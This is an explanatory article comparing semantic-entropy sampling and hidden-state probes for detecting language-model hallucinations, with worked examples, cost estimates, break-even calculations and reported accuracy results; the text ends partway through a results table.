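# Cheap probes or repeated sampling: the trade-off between cost and reliability in detecting language-model hallucinations

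## How the two kinds of detector work

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent answers, or parts of answers, that are factually wrong or unsupported by the source supplied with the question. A model asked for the capital of Australia may reply "Sydney", and a model asked to summarise a contract may add a clause that isn't in it. Hallucinations are often worded just as a correct answer would be, so companies, hospitals and others who deploy a model have reason to add a detector, which gives each answer a risk score and flags the doubtful ones.

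Two kinds of detector look for hallucinations without consulting outside sources. A sampling-based detector asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers the model computes internally while handling the question once. In *ShED-HD*, a paper on detection for devices with little computing power, Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025) say deployers must choose between running the model several times and giving up some accuracy. How stark that choice is depends on what each detector computes.

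### Terms and measures

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. At every layer, the model computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, called a hidden state. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta that appears in many of the experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a ten-token question produces 320 hidden states. The model computes them anyway to answer the question. Whoever runs the model can read them, but a customer who receives only text over the internet usually cannot.

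After its last layer, the model has a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature near 0, the software nearly always picks the most probable token. At 1, it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, so a second run on the same question can give a different answer.

The deployer picks a threshold, and the system flags any answer whose detector score is above it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are hallucinations. The base rate, the share of answers that are hallucinated, is then 20%. If the detector flags 150 of the 200 hallucinations and 80 of the 800 correct answers at a threshold of 0.5, its recall, the share of hallucinations it flags, is 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of correct answers it flags, is 10%. A lower threshold catches more hallucinations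 but also flags more correct answers. If the base rate were 2% and everything else stayed the same, the detector would flag 15 hallucinations and 98 correct answers.

Researchers who want to compare detectors without choosing a threshold mostly report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct answer. For example, if two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.6 and three correct answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the hallucination scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

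AUROC does not change with the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing results across datasets. But it summarizes performance across every possible threshold, including many that no deployer would choose. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore have quite different recall at the false positive rate a deployer can accept.

### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the sampling-based detector that most later work takes as its reference point. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, revised it. The detector relies on the idea that a model without a settled answer will give different answers on different runs. When Farquhar and colleagues repeatedly asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, using identical instructions, some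 runs produced the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and others produced G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations and treat them as a subset of hallucinations.

Counting different answers is hard because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy, a standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads, is 0.94. If the three answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" with the same probabilities, the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, even though the total probability of Paris is now 0.9. Adding the two Paris probabilities together before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33. Semantic entropy is the entropy of sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning.

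Farquhar and colleagues started by sampling ten answers to each question at temperature 1. They also sampled one answer at temperature 0.1, as the model's best attempt, and judged it right or wrong. They used the ten samples only to measure disagreement, and the resulting score applies to the question as much as to the particular answer a user would see.

The software then groups the answers by entailment. One statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. The software compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. For the comparison, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a comparatively small language model trained to recognise entailment, while Farquhar and colleagues settled on prompting the general-purpose model GPT-3.5.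 Both methods include the question in the comparison, because an answer such as "Paris" entails nothing on its own.

The last step is arithmetic. In the simplest version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, the probability of a group is the number of answers in it divided by N, the number of answers sampled. With K groups of sizes n₁ to n_K:

p_k = n_k / N

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

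Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times, and six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The group probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The three entropy terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to a semantic entropy of about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each had a different meaning, which is the maximum for ten samples.

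The probability of each group is its count divided by N, the number of sampled answers, as in Farquhar and colleagues. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) prints a formula that divides by K, the number of groups, instead, and Vathul and colleagues repeat the error. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, dividing by K would give "probabilities" of 2, 1 and 0.33 and an entropy of about −1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1 and this entropy can't be negative.

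A second version uses the model's own token probabilities. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, usually corrected for length because longer answers otherwise tend to get lower probabilities. Adding up the answer probabilities in each group and rescaling the totals to sum to 1 gives the group probabilities. The 2023 paper averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the groups, whereas the 2024 paper weights each logarithm by the probability of its group. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) uses a common division of detectors into white-box methods, which analyse a model's internal states, and black-box methods, which need only its text. It classes semantic entropy as white-box, but the discrete version runs on text alone and so belongs with the black-box methods.

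Grouping is the most fragile step. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their entailment model judged equivalence correctly in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. The software can separate compatible answers or group different ones together. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put the answers in separate groups, which raised the entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), the blog post that accompanied the *Nature* paper, reports that the software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames. The post is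 by OATML, the Oxford machine-learning group that developed the method, which advises anyone using it in production to check real examples from their own application.

Even with better grouping, semantic entropy measures only whether the answers agree in meaning, so it cannot detect a hallucination that the model repeats consistently. Ten answers of "Sydney" give an entropy of 0, exactly as ten answers of "Canberra" do. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They expect such errors where, for instance, the training data contained a common misconception or the model's reasoning fails systematically, and they argue that these errors have different causes and need separate remedies.

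### Sampling for longer texts

Semantic entropy works best on short factual answers, because two paragraphs can agree on some claims and differ on others. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single factual claims and, for each claim, had a language model write questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. To score the claim, they calculated the semantic entropy of the original claim and the new answers for each question, then averaged the results over the questions.

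In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) check each sentence of a model's main response against each of several extra responses to the same prompt (20 in their experiments, sampled at temperature 1). They tried five ways of checking, from counting shared word sequences to measuring contradiction with an entailment model. In the variant that is easiest to follow, a language model reads one extra response at a time and answers yes or no to whether it supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average over all the extra responses, so a sentence that 14 of 20 responses fail to support scores 0.7.

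SelfCheckGPT measures how much the other sampled responses support a particular sentence, without grouping them or computing entropy. Like semantic entropy, it misses falsehoods that the model repeats consistently, because a false claim that appears in all 20 extra responses looks well supported.

### Accuracy probes

Probes start from a different hypothesis, that the model's internal numbers already carry information about whether an answer is right. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) give one reason a model might still write something false: it generates text one token at a time and cannot take a token back. In their example, a sentence places the town of Tiztoutine in "the republic of", a phrase that fits many African countries, but the town is in Morocco, which is a kingdom. No ending could then make the sentence true, and the model finished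 with "Niger". A classifier that reads the hidden state at the end of the sentence might detect the mismatch.

An accuracy probe is a classifier trained on labels that record whether the model's answer was correct. In a forerunner of this approach, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to predict, before answering, the probability that it would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and marked each one right or wrong. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then trained a small extra output on the model, read at the last token of the question, to predict the label.

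The score rose when the prompt included relevant information. It was 18% for an obscure question about which US state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when an encyclopedia article on the Idaho hall came before the question. However, Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model along with the extra output, so their method changes the system it is supposed to monitor. A probe, in the sense used here, leaves the model unchanged.

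Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 short statements, labeled true or false, on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false statements by swapping entries in a table, for example changing "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" to "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They fed each statement to a language model, recorded the hidden states, and trained a separate, small neural network with three hidden layers to output the probability that the statement was true. To keep the network from just learning facts about one topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

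They also had to choose which layer to read. They reasoned that the last layer mainly handles the next token and the early layers handle low-level features of the text, so they tried five layers from the middle of the stack upwards. Researchers still usually pick the layer by trial. *LUMOS* (2026), which uses a version of this probe on multiple-choice questions, tests each layer and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data.

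Later accuracy probes are simpler still. Farquhar and colleagues built a baseline for semantic entropy with the same aim as Kadavath and colleagues' probe, but instead of retraining the model, they fitted a logistic regression to its final hidden state. Logistic regression multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and a learned constant, and converts the total into a probability. For one hidden state of Llama 2 7B, this requires 4,097 learned numbers.

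The labels take the most work to produce. Labeling requires a correct answer to every training question and a way to decide whether the model's answer matches it. Kossen and colleagues judged short replies by word overlap with the reference answer and used GPT-4 to judge full sentences. Public quiz datasets come with reference answers, but a deployer's own questions, such as those about an internal manual or a patient's notes, usually do not, so experts have to write the answers.

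The labels used to train an accuracy probe cover every kind of error, including confidently wrong answers, so the probe can in principle learn to flag errors that semantic entropy must miss. But it may instead learn something about the training questions, such as that the model does badly on one subject, and this pattern may not hold when the questions change.

### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues combined the two kinds of detector in the semantic entropy probe. Like an accuracy probe, it is a classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input, but its training labels come from semantic entropy. It predicts from a single pass whether ten sampled answers would differ in meaning.

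Each training question yields one pair, consisting of a hidden state and a discrete semantic entropy. The researchers let the model write its most probable answer and store a hidden state from that run. They then draw ten more answers to the same question at temperature 1, group them by two-way entailment and compute the entropy. They collect 2,000 pairs for short answers and 1,000 for sentence-length ones.

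Entropy is continuous, but the researchers wanted a yes-or-no target, partly to compare their probe with an accuracy probe on equal terms. So they split the training questions into a low-entropy and a high-entropy class. They chose the cut that minimizes the sum of squared distances between each value and its class average. Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61, 1.89 and 2.30. A cut between 0.33 and 1.61 gives a sum of about 0.31, while the next best cut gives about 1.84, so the first three questions count as low and the other three as high. A logistic regression then learns to predict the class from the hidden state. It still outputs a probability, so a deployer can set the threshold anywhere.

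The researchers tested probes that read the hidden state at two positions. A probe at the last token of the question can warn that an answer is likely to be unreliable before the model generates it, so the system can decline to answer or look for help. A probe at the last token of the finished answer, just before the end-of-text marker, reads a hidden state that reflects both the question and the answer. The researchers also varied the layer, and for their summary results they joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers into one longer input.

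A semantic entropy probe can be trained on any collection of suitable questions, without correct answers, because the language model generates the ten samples and an entailment model groups them. This sampling is still necessary, but only once, for the training set, rather than for every question that users ask afterwards.

Kossen and colleagues also expected semantic entropy to be easier for a probe to learn than correctness. They argue that semantic entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on facts outside it and on reference answers that may contain errors. The argument is plausible, but even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss the errors that semantic entropy misses, such as when the model gives the same wrong answer, "Sydney", ten times.

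Semantic entropy multiplies the cost of each question five to ten times, so researchers built a cheaper probe to imitate it. Opinions differ on how much the extra cost matters. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical workflows, where an undetected error can harm a patient. OATML wrote more generally that the added reliability will often be worth "the extra pennies per query". In the same month, Kossen and colleagues, who belong to the same Oxford group, wrote that the high cost of semantic entropy "may limit its use to only the most critical scenarios". They made that remark to motivate their new probe. It is the source of the distinction between critical uses, which would justify sampling, and routine ones, which would have to make do with a probe. Their experiments used trivia, encyclopedia, biomedical and web-search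 questions, and did not sort them by the harm a wrong answer could do.

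## What each detector costs

Kossen and colleagues' 5- to 10-fold figure refers to computation, since sampling-based detectors typically generate 5 to 10 answers to each question. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) gives a typical range of 5 to 20 samples, and *SELFDOUBT* (2026), a paper on models that reason at length before answering, puts the multiple at 10 to 20.

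Besides using computation, a detector can make the user wait, take up memory on the processor that runs the model, add to the bill from a model provider, and need labels and training before it scores its first answer. Some detectors also need access to the model's internals, so a customer can't use them if the provider doesn't sell that access. Sampling uses a lot of resources per question but needs almost no preparation, whereas a probe uses very few per question but needs preparation for each model.

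### Sampling

A system that shows the user one answer and samples N more generates N + 1 answers, or eleven with the ten samples that Farquhar and colleagues drew. It then groups the samples by meaning. Comparing every pair would take N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten samples, and each comparison can take two entailment judgements, one in each direction.

The actual number is usually much lower, because the software compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group. Ten answers with the same meaning take 9 comparisons. Six answers of "Canberra", followed by three of "Sydney" and one of "Melbourne", take 12. Grouping takes more comparisons when the answers vary more in meaning, and it needs all 45 only when all ten differ. *SeSE* (2025) counted the groups in answers by Llama 3.1 70B and usually found one or two on trivia questions and arithmetic word problems, but six or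 more on about 30% of the questions from SQuAD, a set written about Wikipedia passages.

Grouping short answers by meaning adds little computation. Kuhn and colleagues used a small entailment model and considered the computation for grouping small compared with that for generating the answers. For sentence-length answers, however, Kossen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment, so grouping ten answers can take up to 90 calls to a commercial model.

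Sampling more answers need not increase delay as much as it increases computation. The samples don't depend on one another, so a machine with spare capacity can generate them all at once, and the user waits for the slowest sample and the grouping instead of eleven answers in a row. The system can also process the prompt (the question with any instructions and documents) once, cache the intermediate results, and start every sample from there. But it still has to generate every token of every sample, so a busy server writing eleven answers for one user has less capacity for other users.

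How much the cache saves depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. In a hypothetical case where the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the answer has 50, and a generated token costs five times as much as a prompt token, one answer costs as much as 1,250 prompt tokens. Eleven separate requests cost 13,750, or 11 times as much. With a cached prompt that is charged for only once, eleven answers cost 3,750, or 3 times as much. A 5-to-10-fold estimate can therefore overstate the cost for a system that gives short answers about long documents, provided that the model's provider passes the saving on.

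Caching the prompt saves little when a model writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. If the model in the example first writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning, one answer costs 16,250 and eleven answers with a cached prompt cost 168,750, or 10.4 times as much. The detector then adds 30,500 generated tokens to each question instead of 500. *SELFDOUBT* calls sampling "particularly prohibitive" for reasoning models because a single pass already takes thousands of tokens.

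Parallel samples also take up memory, since the model stores intermediate results for every token of every unfinished answer. Llama 2 7B stores about half a megabyte per token at 16-bit precision, so ten answers of 50 tokens need about 250 MB, and ten of 3,000 tokens need about 15 GB, more than the model itself. Many newer models store less per token. A deployer can also draw fewer samples. The method in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) draws them one at a time and stops once its estimate of the entropy is precise enough.

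### Probes and other internal methods

A linear probe that reads one hidden state of Llama 2 7B performs 4,096 multiplications, while the model performs roughly 7 billion for every token. The probe's arithmetic is therefore negligible, and the added time comes from collecting the hidden states and running the surrounding software.

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) timed a probe they call QAOD in *When Answers Stray from Questions*. It reads the language model's hidden states at the last token of the question and the last token of the answer, in 15 layers. From each answer vector it subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the question vector, then passes selected numbers to a small neural network. On trivia questions, detection added 0.0126 seconds per question to the roughly 0.64 seconds spent generating the answer, an increase of about 2%. They processed questions in batches of 256,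 so the ratio may differ for a system that answers one question at a time.

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) measured an even smaller overhead in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*. They compared five classifiers, ranging from a small network that averages all the hidden states to more complex ones that weigh different layers and tokens against each other. Over 50 questions, Llama 2 7B took an average of 4.33 seconds to generate an answer, and the classifiers took between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds. No user would notice the added delay, especially since the generation time itself varied by more than half a second.

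These classifiers read all 32 layers at up to 96 tokens, which produces up to 24 MB of hidden states per answer, and they used 585 to 629 MB of GPU memory. A probe that reads one layer at one token needs only 8 KB of hidden states.

Neither paper separately reports how much storing the hidden states slows the model down, but *HIVE* (2026) reports that it added 9.81% to generation time. That test used a diffusion language model, which refines a whole answer over several steps instead of writing it token by token, so the figure may not apply to ordinary models. Still, it suggests that collecting the hidden states can take longer than classifying them. If the server has already discarded the hidden states, the model has to read the finished answer again, as in *TriLens* (2026), which uses one extra pass per answer. That pass processes all the tokens together, so it takes much less time than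 generating them did.

A probe that reads the last token of the question can even save computation, because the model doesn't generate answers that the system would withhold.

Some internal methods need far more computing resources. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a hidden state into a much longer vector of mostly zeros. For Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, each autoencoder turns 3,584 numbers into 131,072. The detector does this in 13 layers, and a linear probe then reads 100 of the resulting numbers. Chen and colleagues put the total resources needed at 2.3 times those of a plain forward pass, which is one run of the text through the model. The pass accounts for 1.0, the autoencoders for 0.8 and the probe for 0.5.

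The figure for the autoencoders is plausible. Each one performs about 470 million multiplications per token, so 13 of them perform about 6 billion, against roughly 9 billion for the model. The figure for the probe is harder to explain, because a linear probe with 100 inputs performs only 100 multiplications. Chen and colleagues don't report times in seconds that would show where the rest comes from.

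*Grad Detect* (2026) also roughly doubles the running time. It uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in each of the model's parameters would change its output. Computing them requires a second pass, backwards through the model. A plain pass took 45 milliseconds and the full method took 92. The backward pass accounted for 38 of the extra 47 milliseconds. Computing gradients for only the last five layers reduced the total to 68 milliseconds.

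The same papers give less reliable figures for the cost of sampling. *Grad Detect* lists semantic entropy with ten samples at 450 milliseconds. That is exactly the time ten plain passes take, with none left for grouping the samples, so the figure appears to have been calculated from the number of passes. Chen and colleagues give SelfCheckGPT with five samples a cost of exactly 5.0 in one table and 6.5 in another. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) puts five samples at 20 seconds or more per passage, but describes this as an order-of-magnitude estimate from published configurations, without a test on the same machine. These figures show that sampling costs more than a probe, but they are too imprecise for planning a budget.

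The table below compares the reported costs. All the processors are graphics processors made by Nvidia.

| Source | Detector | Model and processor | Total cost (answer or plain pass alone = 1) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salehmohamed and colleagues | Five probes on all layers | Llama 2 7B, A100 | 1.0003 to 1.0015 | Timed |
| Yao and colleagues | QAOD probe | Qwen3 14B, A100 | 1.02 | Timed |
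| *HIVE* | Storing hidden states only | Dream 7B, H100 | 1.10 | Timed |
| *Grad Detect* | Gradients, all layers | Qwen2.5 3B, A100 | 2.04 | Timed |
| Chen and colleagues | Autoencoders and probe | Gemma 2 9B, RTX 4090 | 2.3 | Ratio, no times given |
| Chen and colleagues | SelfCheckGPT, 5 samples | Gemma 2 9B, RTX 4090 | 5.0 | Count of passes |
| *Grad Detect* | Semantic entropy, 10 samples | Qwen2.5 3B, A100 | 10 | Apparently a count of passes |

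### Set-up costs and the break-even volume

Semantic entropy needs no training, so a deployer can apply it to a new model immediately, although choosing a good threshold still requires some test questions. A probe needs training examples from the model it will monitor.

Most of the computation needed to set up a semantic entropy probe goes into sampling. Kossen and colleagues generated 22,000 answers, 11 per question, for their short-answer training set. Fitting the logistic regression then needed only a CPU. They estimate that the results in their paper took about 300 GPU-hours, but that total covers five models, four datasets and many comparisons, so a single probe should take a fraction of that time.

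An accuracy probe needs no repeated sampling, but it does need labelled answers for training. Yao and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to check answers against references on three of their four datasets. Collecting hidden states and training the probe typically took no more than a few hours on one A100 GPU for each model and dataset. Salehmohamed and colleagues labelled about 15,000 answers without human annotators, mainly by asking a second model whether the source passage supported each answer. They acknowledge that this second model can be biased. They also stored every hidden state their classifiers might use, which takes 24 MB per answer, or about 250 GB for the 10,500 training and development answers.

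To get better labels, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o label each answer and a human expert review the labels, with the expert's judgement final where they disagreed. The remaining set-up took about 8 hours of GPU time. In medicine or law, where reviewers' time is expensive, the labels could easily cost more than the computing.

A deployer who changes the model has to repeat much of this work. The new model's hidden states may have a different length (4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B but 8,192 in Llama 2 70B), and even vectors of the same length may encode information differently. Salehmohamed and colleagues warn that probes trained on Llama 2 may not work on other models unless the deployer repeats the labelling and extraction. The deployer can reuse the old questions and reference answers, but has to collect and label the new model's answers.

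A probe becomes cheaper than sampling once its savings have covered the set-up cost. The number of questions this takes is the break-even volume:

break-even volume = set-up cost / (cost of sampling per question − cost of the probe per question)

A semantic entropy probe requires little computation. Training it on 2,000 questions takes 22,000 generated answers, and each question it later scores saves ten. It therefore makes up for the answers used in training after 2,200 questions, which a busy service would reach within a day. This estimate leaves out the small amount of computation the probe itself uses and the work of grouping answers by meaning, which is needed both to train the probe and to use repeated sampling.

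Labels and engineering time considerably raise the number of questions needed before a probe becomes cheaper than repeated sampling. In an example with invented prices, an accuracy probe costs $10,000 to set up, mostly for expert labels, and an ordinary answer costs $0.002. Ten samples cost $0.02 per question, so the probe breaks even after 500,000 questions. At 10,000 questions a day, that takes 50 days. At 500 a day, it takes 1,000 days, by which time the deployer has probably replaced the model and paid for another probe. If the model reasons at length and an answer costs $0.05, ten samples cost $0.50, and the probe breaks even after 20,000 questions, or 40 days at 500 a day.

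So a hospital department with a few hundred questions a day and a cheap model might spend less on sampling than on a probe, even though the probe costs almost nothing to run. The formula assumes both detectors catch the same errors. If the probe misses more, its cost per question should include the expected cost of the extra misses, and if that cost is large enough, the probe never breaks even.

### Access to the model

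Many deployers only receive text from someone else's model, so they cannot make this calculation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their probe does not directly apply to closed models accessed over the internet, which they call a significant and growing share of deployed systems.

Customers of a closed model can usually ask it the same question again, which is enough for some sampling-based detectors. According to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), SelfCheckGPT needs only the generated text, while the usual version of semantic entropy also needs token probabilities. Commercial services often withhold these probabilities, so their customers would use the discrete version.

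A company that runs Llama on its own machines can train a probe on the model's hidden states, but a company that rents the same model through a hosted service may receive only text. The provider of a closed model could run a probe internally and return a risk score with every answer. Unless it does, its customers can only pay for repeated samples, do without them, or run an observer model. An observer is a second, open model that reads the first model's text, so that the observer's hidden states can be probed instead. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), the observer's pass took 60 to 198 milliseconds on an A100.

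## How large the accuracy gap is

To use the break-even formula, a deployer needs to know how many more errors the probe would miss than sampling would. In work published in 2024, sampling-based detectors were more accurate than probes on short answers to factual questions. In 2025, probes matched sampling on answers several paragraphs long in one paper and beat it by a wide margin in another.

The accuracy gap is the difference in detection quality between a sampling-based detector and a probe on the same answers. It can be measured in AUROC points, where one point is 0.01. Given 100 pairs, each with one hallucination and one correct answer, a detector that leads by 5 points ranks about 5 more pairs correctly than the other detector.

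### Short factual questions

Kossen and colleagues tested their semantic entropy probe on four question sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (questions written about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ Open (questions people had typed into Google). Llama 2 70B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini answered as briefly as possible, in about 15 characters. In a separate test, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B answered in one sentence of about 100 characters, which the paper calls "long-form" although it is much shorter than a typical chatbot reply. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the share of questions they answered correctly ranged from 20.7% for Mistral 7B on SQuAD to 88.5% for Llama 3 70B on TriviaQA.

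Each semantic entropy probe was compared with an accuracy probe trained on the same number of examples and with three detectors that need ten extra answers per question: semantic entropy itself, naive entropy and p(True). Naive entropy averages the model's token log-probabilities over the samples without grouping the samples by meaning. p(True), from Kadavath and colleagues, prompts the model to judge whether its main answer is true, given the ten samples and ten worked examples with correct verdicts.

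Kossen and colleagues tested the probes both on the dataset that supplied their training questions and on other datasets. For the averages below, they trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other three. They consider this the more realistic test because users' questions will rarely match a training set. The table shows the semantic entropy probe's lead over the accuracy probe in AUROC points, averaged over datasets, with standard errors. Negative values mean the accuracy probe did better.

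| Model | Answers | Same dataset | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Short | +2.8 ± 1.4 | +10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | +2.1 ± 0.8 | +9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Short | −0.5 ± 2.6 | +7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | Short | +1.3 ± 0.7 | +7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | One sentence | −1.9 ± 7.5 | +2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | One sentence | −2.0 ± 2.1 | +6.2 ± 1.9 |

On questions like those in their training data, the two probes were about equally accurate, even though the semantic entropy probe was trained without any correct answers. On unseen datasets, the semantic entropy probe was more accurate for every model, by 2.2 to 10.5 points.

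The probe may partly learn the format of the question. Of the four datasets, only BioASQ has many yes-or-no questions, which usually have low semantic entropy because few different answers are possible. For Llama 2 7B, recognising a yes-or-no question would help a lot in predicting the entropy, and Kossen and colleagues think this is why even early layers did well on BioASQ. A second experiment suggests that the probe also detects the model's uncertainty. They added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, which raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although none of its training questions had come with a passage.

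None of the figures in the table measures the gap between probes and sampling. Kossen and colleagues state that their probes approach the three ten-sample detectors but do not match them, for both short answers and sentences. They show this only in bar charts without printed values, so readers can only estimate the gap by eye. The 10.5 points for Mistral 7B are the probe's lead over another probe, so they do not show that it came close to semantic entropy.

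Probes probably fall further behind on datasets they weren't trained on. Semantic entropy and naive entropy use no training data, so only probes lose accuracy because the data is unfamiliar. Kossen and colleagues expected that training on more than their 2,000 examples would narrow the gap.

### Why length matters

A one-word answer is either right or wrong, but a biography of several paragraphs may contain thirty correct claims and five false ones, and a single score for the whole text would not help a reader find the false ones. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes detecting hallucinations in such long answers, without a reference text to check against, as the more challenging problem.

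Sampling takes much more computation for longer answers because the software has to check each claim or sentence separately. For a biography with 30 claims, the method of Farquhar and colleagues would need 270 short answers if it used three questions per claim and three answers per question, plus the model calls that write the questions and compare the answers. For a biography with 30 sentences, SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples would generate 20 more biographies and check each sentence against each of them, making 600 checks.

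Splitting the text into claims and writing questions about them can also introduce errors. A claim taken out of its paragraph may no longer show who "she" is, and a vague question may have several correct answers. *FactSelfCheck* splits text more finely, into single facts stored as a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations. Its sentence-level accuracy was only comparable to that of leading sampling methods, so the finer division showed in more detail where the errors were but did not find more of the faulty sentences.

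A probe doesn't need this splitting and matching. The model computes each token's hidden state using all the preceding text, so the state can already reflect whom "she" refers to. The probe turns that state into a score as soon as the token appears. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues had already trained probes to mark hallucinated passages within longer outputs, on three tasks in which the model writes from a supplied source. On the kind of data they were trained on, the probes detected hallucinations reliably and reached 95% of their best performance as early as the fourth layer.

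### Probes for long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, extended token-by-token scoring to facts about the world. They had models answer prompts from LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for detailed factual answers, and from their own LongFact++, which is ten times larger and includes biographies, scientific citations and landmark US court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled the entities (names, places, dates, quantities and citations) in each answer. An entity counted as hallucinated if Claude found it unsupported or could not verify it.

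Labels for entities are easier to use than labels for claims because an entity occupies particular tokens, usually about five. The error may still be in only one of them; in "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits might be wrong. The training procedure therefore starts by treating every token of a hallucinated entity as wrong and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each entity. At test time, an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

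The simpler of their two probes is a logistic regression that reads one hidden state per token, at a layer 95% of the way up the stack. The other adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), a common method for adjusting a large model cheaply. A layer multiplies its input x by large matrices of learned numbers. LoRA leaves each such matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

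output = Wx + BAx

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. Obeso and colleagues trained the classifier together with such adapters in the layers below it, so that those layers learned to produce hidden states that make errors easier to detect.

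Unlike a linear probe, the adapters change what the model writes. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues added a training penalty for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities. At the setting they describe as a good balance, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still reached an AUROC of 0.89 on LongFact, and GPT-4.1 chose its answers over the original model's in 52.8% of comparisons. A deployer who wants exactly the original answers would have to run the adapted model over the finished text in a second pass.

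They compared the probes with several baselines, including two measures of uncertainty. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which the model already computes when it generates the answer. For semantic entropy, they took the text up to each entity, sampled ten short continuations and had GPT-4.1 group them by meaning. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The probes were not trained on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts, or MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

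| Test set | Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long) | 8B | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact (long) | 70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long) | 8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench (long) | 70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short) | 8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
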